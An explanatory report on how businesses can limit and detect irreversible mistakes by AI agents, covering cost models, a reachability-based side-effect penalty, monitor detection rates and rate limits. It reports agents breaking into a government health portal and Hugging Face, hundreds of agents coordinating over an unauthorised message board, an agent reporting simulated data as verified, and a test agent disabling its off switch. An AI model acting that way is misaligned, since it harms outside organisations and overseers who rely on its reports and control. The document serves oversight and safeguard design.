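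An agent can make more small mistakes than people can repair in time. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 2,000 records, mixed in with thousands of correct deletions, and someone notices after five days, with ten days left before the records expire. An employee who has to check each case can restore 120 records a day, so 1,200 are saved and 800 are lost. Restoring any one of them would have taken only a few minutes, so they would all count as reversible under a rule that classifies each deletion separately. A daily limit on deletions would have kept the total low enough for the employee to handle.

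Disclosures that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. Suppose an agent tells an outsider that the average salary in a team of five is £40,000. After one person leaves, it gives the average for the remaining four as £38,000. Neither answer reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that the person who left earned £48,000 (five times 40,000 minus four times 38,000). The agent, or software that checks its messages, needs a record of the first answer to detect the problem with the second.

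### How often agents take irreversible actions

The available counts differ widely. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and judged about 8,000 of them (0.8%) irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list of 536 tools, 115 (21.5%) are in the irreversible class. Among the tools that change something, the share is 56.7%.

Much of the gap arises because Anthropic counted actions and Waghmare and Sufi counted tools. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If the agent sends one email in a hundred calls, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 1% of its calls are. Waghmare and Sufi also rated each tool by the worst thing it can do, whereas in Anthropic's study Claude judged each call individually. The two studies also used different definitions, so they may have applied different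 standards.

The 0.8% average is a poor guide to any particular business. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where files and version control make many actions easy to undo. Anthropic published only the average, but if the rate were, hypothetically, 0.2% in software engineering and 1.4% elsewhere, the average would still be about 0.8%, and an agent outside software engineering would take seven times as many irreversible actions per call. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to tasks with long sequences of calls, such as repeated file edits. And because Claude judged each call in isolation, it could not detect harm that builds up over many calls.

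The 21.5% figure is no more reliable. In the AI-assisted review described earlier, Sufi classed 65 of 148 tools as irreversible, whereas the draft had classed only 34 of the 150 sampled tools that way. This suggests that the draft's figure is too low, but the review doesn't give a better estimate for the whole list because the sample deliberately included more of the rarer classes.

Even 0.8% per call adds up over a long task. If calls were independent, the chance that a run of 100 would include at least one irreversible call would be

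1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain runs, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that fixes code may send none. Suppose 8% of calls are irreversible in one run out of ten, and none are in the other nine. The average is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of runs would include an irreversible call. This makes approval easier to organise, since most runs would never need it and reviewers would get about eight requests for each of the others.

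Most irreversible actions are correct. If one call in a hundred is wrong, as in the cost model at the start of this reference, and irreversible calls go wrong as often as others, then one call in 12,500 is both wrong and irreversible. A company whose agents make a million calls a month would have about 80 such mistakes a month. Some would be trivial, such as a typo in an email to a customer, so the number of mistakes is a poor measure of the harm.

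### Measuring which states an agent has put out of reach

Researchers have also tried to define irreversibility mathematically. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising an agent for making states of the world unreachable. The penalty is meant to keep agents from doing needless damage without anyone listing every kind of damage in advance.

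In the simplest version, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is the highest probability with which an agent starting from state *x* could ever get to state *y*. Let *s* be the current state and *s*′ a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The relative reachability penalty is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max[*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0],

where the sum runs over all *n* possible states *y*. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains in one state don't cancel losses in another.

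Suppose the world has only two states, one in which a file exists and one in which it doesn't, and the agent deletes the file.

| State to reach | If the agent had done nothing | After deletion, no backup | After deletion, with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| File exists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| File deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | – | 0.5 | 0 |

Without a backup, the penalty is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5. With a backup that always works, it is zero. If the file can be restored in only one attempt, with a 90% chance of success, the penalty is 0.05. Another version of the measure also penalizes slow repairs by multiplying reachability by a factor such as 0.99 for every step needed. A restore that always works but takes ten steps then gives a penalty of about 0.048.

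The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage. If three files have no backups, destroying one makes half of the eight possible combinations of intact and destroyed files unreachable, destroying two makes three-quarters unreachable, and destroying all three makes seven-eighths unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty for any irreversible change. An agent that had broken one vase would then have no incentive to avoid breaking a hundred more.

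Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to the side, which took slightly longer. With the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner because it got the full penalty either way. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side.

The agent subtracts the penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from its reward for the task. It can therefore still take an irreversible action that the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, if the reward is large enough. But someone has to choose the weight, and if it is too high, the agent won't make the omelette.

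In the two-state example, the penalty is 0.5 whether the file was a temporary download or the only copy of someone's thesis. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. The measure also counts only the time that recovery takes, so a one-step recovery that costs £50,000 gets the same penalty as a free one.

Using inaction as the baseline causes another problem, because the penalty omits any harm that would also have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the paper's example, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. The penalty can also miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase stays intact until it reaches the end, so a comparison made when the agent puts it there would miss the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore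 compare how things would turn out later with and without the agent's action. Setting up a rule to delete old files in 30 days is similar to putting the vase on the belt, because the files stay intact until the rule takes effect.

The result also depends on which states the model includes. Suppose the only two states are "message posted" and "message not posted". If an agent posts a private message and then deletes it, the state is "message not posted" again and the penalty is zero, even if ten people have read the message. The penalty would count the disclosure only if the model had a separate state for "people know".

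The simplest reachability penalty also doesn't penalise an agent for deleting a backup while the original still exists. The agent could always make another copy, so every state remains reachable. This assumes the best possible behaviour from then on, but people keep backups in case someone makes a mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem in a test where the agent could disable its own off switch. With inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability, but not when it covered gains as well. This is probably because an agent that has been switched off can reach very little, so staying on counts as a gain. But penalising gains also discourages an agent from making useful changes. For real systems, forbidding agents to touch off switches and backups is simpler than relying on a general penalty. The exact reachability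 measure is also impractical outside such small test worlds, since it requires comparing every pair of states.

### The objection that almost everything is irreversible

A critic could say that no action is ever fully undone. An agent that edits a file and then restores it has still used electricity and taken a few seconds. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, creating a table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left an empty internal table behind. If such effects make an action irreversible, requiring approval for irreversible actions means requiring it for every action.

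People who design undo systems use a less strict test. Waghmare and Sufi call a restoration exact if specified parts of the system match, and for Git they leave out details such as some timestamps. Zhai and colleagues leave out computing costs and elapsed time, which nobody can recover. These choices are reasonable because the differences don't matter to anyone. An empty internal table doesn't affect a database's users, but a missing customer record does. The test should therefore be whether the people affected by a mistake would accept the difference that remains after the repair.

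Which actions count as irreversible depends on who must accept the remedy. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as compensable only if the remedy is accepted by the "principal", the party whose authority and means of recovery they are assessing. Zhai and colleagues require a result that fits the user's revised instructions. Neither condition mentions third parties. Suppose a clinic's agent sends a patient's diagnosis to her employer. The clinic might think that an apology and £200 settle the matter, while the patient, who now has to work with people who know, might not. The mistake is compensable by the clinic's standard, but the patient's answer should decide the class because she has to live with the remaining harm.

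Owners can't consult everyone after each mistake, so they need to settle some questions about acceptable differences beforehand. TaskVM, a system by Yang and colleagues, lets a user list the facts that must not change. For example, someone who asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day can specify that a flight booking must stay the same. A separate program then checks the screen to see whether the listed facts have changed. This makes it easier to check whether a difference is acceptable. However, the check covers only facts that the user thought to list and that appear on the screen, and the user may not think of other people's interests.

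Acceptance can also be too weak a test of whether a loss can be compensated. A person who takes a payment for an injured hand hasn't agreed that the money is as good as the hand, and may take it because nothing better is available. Compensation is acceptable only if the person considers the matter put right, and a signed settlement doesn't prove that. If a settlement were enough, nearly every loss would count as compensable, because courts and insurers put a price on almost anything.

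People will still disagree about cases in the middle, such as an embarrassing but harmless email to a colleague. The owner can often ask the colleague whether a remedy would be acceptable. But if an agent has published a file and nobody knows who has copied it or whom it might harm, the owner has no one to ask. The owner then has no basis for assuming that any remedy would be acceptable, and should treat the release as irreversible.

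## Whether mistakes are found in time when agents act fast

Someone or something has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. Correcting actions afterwards removes the wait for approval, but it lets the agent keep building on its mistakes until somebody finds them.

Suppose an agent is updating supplier accounts at 20 actions a minute and starts making the same mistake in each one. If nobody notices for 45 minutes, it makes 900 mistakes. At two minutes per repair, an employee needs 30 hours to fix them. If ten copies of the same model make the mistake at once, the repairs take 300 hours, which is seven and a half weeks for one person working full time.

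If people check every action, review effort grows with the number of actions. At 15 seconds per check, one agent would keep five reviewers busy. Recovery effort depends instead on how many errors need repair. If 1% of the 900 actions are wrong and nothing else relies on them, the nine repairs take 18 minutes, or two minutes each. The 30 hours of repairs comes from later actions building on earlier ones. If the agent saved a wrong exchange rate in its first action and used it in all the others, that single error would require 900 repairs.

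Correcting actions afterwards can also require the review that was skipped beforehand. If nine of 900 actions are wrong and the log doesn't show which, someone has to check all 900. That takes 3 hours and 45 minutes, far longer than the repairs.

### How errors spread through a run

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains how an early error can persist. For example, an agent produces a table without applying a necessary filter, and later steps reuse the table as if it were correct. The finished work can then be internally consistent but still wrong.

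In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. In the software and terminal runs, every step was also labelled right or wrong, so the researchers could compare what happened after right and wrong steps.

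| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Some of this gap may come from differences between tasks, because an agent given a task too hard for it will make many mistakes even if none of them causes the next.

Errors also don't necessarily multiply without limit. On these figures, if the chance of an error depended only on the step before, a streak of wrong steps would last about 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. *World Model Science* (2026) likewise found that the spread of errors changed with how deeply steps depended on each other but stayed bounded in its tests.

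A short series of wrong decisions can leave a lot to repair. Rahman and colleagues judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. An agent that prepares 40 quotes in good faith from a wrong exchange rate might therefore be counted as having made one wrong step, although its owner has 40 quotes to correct.

### How often agents notice

In the same study, among runs that contained a mistake, agents never acknowledged their first one in 38.5% and never completed the task in 69.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, an agent caught its mistake in about one run in seven. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who read only the end of the log would have seen no sign of trouble.

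Feedback from the surrounding system made a large difference. In software engineering, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, but the agents still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had overlooked. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%, apparently because the terminal gave them less help in finding a repair that worked. An owner can therefore improve detection by adding tests to the system, without a better agent. (Rahman and colleagues describe the results on noticing and recovery as directional, since they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.)

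Agents also ignore evidence they already have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence contradicting the mistake was present before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses removed all of the wrong information. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the wrong information that had led to the mistake. The sample exaggerates the problem because it leaves out every run in which agents fixed a mistake and went on to succeed.

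The symptoms of a mistake can also appear long after it is made. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used, the typical mistake occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and its visible symptom appeared about two-thirds of a run later. In a one-hour run at 20 actions a minute, the mistake would occur at about 11 minutes and the symptom would appear 40 minutes later, after another 800 actions. This calculation is only an illustration, because most runs in the study were much shorter.

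### How well other software finds the mistakes

If agents seldom catch their own errors, a separate model could check their logs. Rahman and colleagues gave six language models the complete record of each run and asked whether it contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. The table shows results for three of the models. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published figures.

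| Model and type of run | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs wrongly flagged | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 71% | 48% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, computer use | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | 51% | 25% |

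False alarms matter more in real work than in this test, where at least half of the software and terminal runs had failed. If only ten software runs in a thousand failed, a monitor with GPT-5.5's rates would flag eight of them, along with 542 runs that were fine. Someone would have to review more than half of the agent's runs. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only 168 good runs but would miss seven of the ten failures. Newer models may do better.

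The monitor also has to locate the first mistake, because that determines how much to undo. Placing it too late leaves some wrong actions in place, while placing it too early undoes good work as well. In a test where software runs averaged 28 steps, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of failed software runs. Locating it in a run of 900 actions would probably be harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of runs, models lost more accuracy in finding the first error than in judging individual steps.

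Special training seems to help models find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, on their labelled runs, and report that it located first mistakes better than the large models. On one set of tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% when Scout chose the best of five attempts at each task. But choosing among finished attempts only works if none has taken effect yet, so this result supports checking beforehand as much as monitoring afterwards. This method also requires the agent to do each task five times.

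People could instead check a random sample. At 20 actions a minute, checking 2% means reading 24 actions an hour, or six minutes of work at 15 seconds each. If every action is wrong, the first bad one appears in the sample after 50 actions on average, or two and a half minutes. If only one action in a hundred is wrong, it takes 5,000 actions, or more than four hours. Sampling can therefore find a repeated fault with little reviewing time, but a mistake that happens only once has a 98% chance of never appearing in the sample. These times also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would take about 18 minutes on average to notice a fault that affects every action.

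### Two discoveries in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long it can take to discover an agent's mistake outside a test. In both, agents got into other organisations' systems. That is not a typical business error, so the incidents are useful here only for how long discovery took.

The first concerns a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

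| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem and takes the site offline | 88 |

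OpenAI found the breach through a review of billions of past agent runs, not through an alarm, and it began that review only after the Hugging Face attack in July. The agency hadn't noticed the breach either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said investigators would look at why government systems missed it.

A third of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the problem. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The email then sat unread for a day and a half because it went to an inbox for tips from the public. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and says the company should have handled its response better.

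The first account of the damage was also incomplete. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its statement on 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) largely reproduces, listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both, OpenAI said there was no sign that the model had viewed patients' records. The discrepancy over credentials matters for correction because an organisation that thinks its passwords are safe has no reason to replace them.

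The second incident was much shorter. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI realised only after that post that they were its own, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. (OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.)

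Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the agents took about 17,600 actions. Over three days, that is about four a minute, only a fifth of the rate in the supplier example. If they had continued at that rate until 20 July, they would have taken about 53,000. The victim ended the attack a week before the agents' owner traced it, so an owner also needs a way for outsiders to report what its agents are doing and someone ready to act on those reports.

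Earlier signs included unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July, both listed in the contents of OpenAI's technical report on the attack. OpenAI also claims in the report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. It had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do. The nine days may therefore overstate the delay in a product with all its safeguards running, but OpenAI made its claim about detection after the attack and about its own system.

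### When copies go wrong together

Copies of one model have the same training, and a company often gives them the same instructions and data. If one copy misreads an invoice layout, the others probably will too.

Suppose each of ten copies of an agent has a 1% chance per day of making a mistake that takes 30 hours to repair. If the copies fail independently, at least one fails on roughly one day in ten, and repairs average three hours a day. If they always fail together, the average is the same, but the work comes as 300 hours of repairs on one day in a hundred. A company that staffed for the average would cope with the independent failures but be overwhelmed when all ten copies failed at once.

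Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries and gave each other assignments, so an owner can't assume that agents will fail independently just because each has its own task. Because these agents communicated, the case doesn't show how often separate copies make the same mistake.

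A monitor can also miss the same problems as the agents. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a checker with the same information as the agent added little. They judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of their failed runs, but they didn't test such a reviewer.

Shared mistakes do have two advantages. Ten copies making the same error produce ten times as many complaints as one, so somebody may notice sooner. If the errors are identical, an engineer may also be able to write one program that repairs all 9,000 actions in an afternoon. The two-minute figure is based on a person handling each case separately, which would be necessary if the right correction differed between suppliers.

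### Alarms, limits and pauses

People who favour correction can reply that an owner could shorten the 45-minute delay or slow the agent down in the meantime. The table shows how some possible safeguards would apply to the supplier example. The last column gives how long 900 actions would take when nothing is wrong.

| Safeguard | Wrong actions | Repair work | Time for 900 good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
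| None | 900 | 30 hours | 45 minutes |
| Alarm that stops the agent after two minutes | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 45 minutes, plus false alarms |
| Limit of five actions a minute | 225 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Limit of 200 actions a day | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | Finishes on the fifth day |
| Batches of 100 with a five-minute check between them | Up to 100 | Up to 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |

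An alarm is the only one of these that shortens the delay without slowing correct work, but only if it detects the mistake, and simple tests can miss many. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible, and a simple text search missed 77% of the 65. False alarms also take time. If the agent has to wait ten minutes for someone to dismiss each one, and there is one for every hour of work, it is idle for a seventh of the time.

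A rate limit reduces how much an agent does before someone finds a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake, and it slows every correct task. A daily limit doesn't slow small jobs, but it holds up large ones. It also works much better than a rate limit when a mistake goes unnoticed for a long time. If a mistake went unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did, an agent limited to five actions a minute could take 388,800 actions, while one limited to 200 a day could take 10,800. Repairing those 10,800 actions would still take 360 hours, at two minutes each.

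Owners can make limits slow the agent less by counting only actions that change something, so that it can read and search at full speed. They also have to apply the limit to all copies together, because ten copies limited to 200 actions a day each can still make 2,000 mistakes a day.

A check that enforces a limit needs a record of what the agent has already done. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that ordinary permission systems judge each request separately, so they can't take account of what an agent did earlier in the session. Tallam's design keeps such a record, and it can allow, block, defer or roll back an action, or pause the agent. In tests of its central part, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so the checking itself would hardly slow an agent down. Tallam has not yet tested the whole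 system with live agents.

A pause between batches helps only if someone or something checks for mistakes during it. If the check had a 13.6% chance of catching the fault each time, the agent would get through about seven batches, or 735 actions, on average before the check caught it, not much better than with no pauses. A real check would probably do better, because a hundred identical errors should be easier to spot than a single bad command. An owner who has no check could wait 45 minutes after each batch to give suppliers time to complain, but the 900 actions would then take 6 hours and 45 minutes, nine times as long as without pauses.

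### When there isn't time to repair everything

Repairs also have to be finished within the recovery window, so the faster repair work builds up, the sooner someone has to notice the mistake. In the supplier example, every minute of delay creates 40 minutes of repair work. Suppose the supplier system lets users undo any change for 48 hours, and three employees can each spend eight hours a day on repairs. They can do 48 hours of work before the window closes, which is enough only if someone notices the mistake within 72 minutes. If ten copies of the agent make the mistake at the same time, someone has to notice within about seven minutes.

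A delay is worse when it outlasts the period in which mistakes can be undone, because extra staff can't help then. If an agent wrongly deleted the same number of Salesforce records every day for 54 days before somebody noticed, only those from the last 15 days would still be in the Recycle Bin, and nearly three-quarters would be gone.

Silent errors, such as an edit that changes the wrong lines of a file and reports success, make it hard to know whether the time allowed for catching mistakes is long enough. The owner has records only of the mistakes that somebody found, and those were probably the easiest to find. Planting harmless errors and timing how long they go unnoticed would give a better estimate of how long detection takes, as long as some of the planted errors raise no alarm. The owner could then limit how many changes the agent makes, so that staff could still repair them after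 the longest of those delays.
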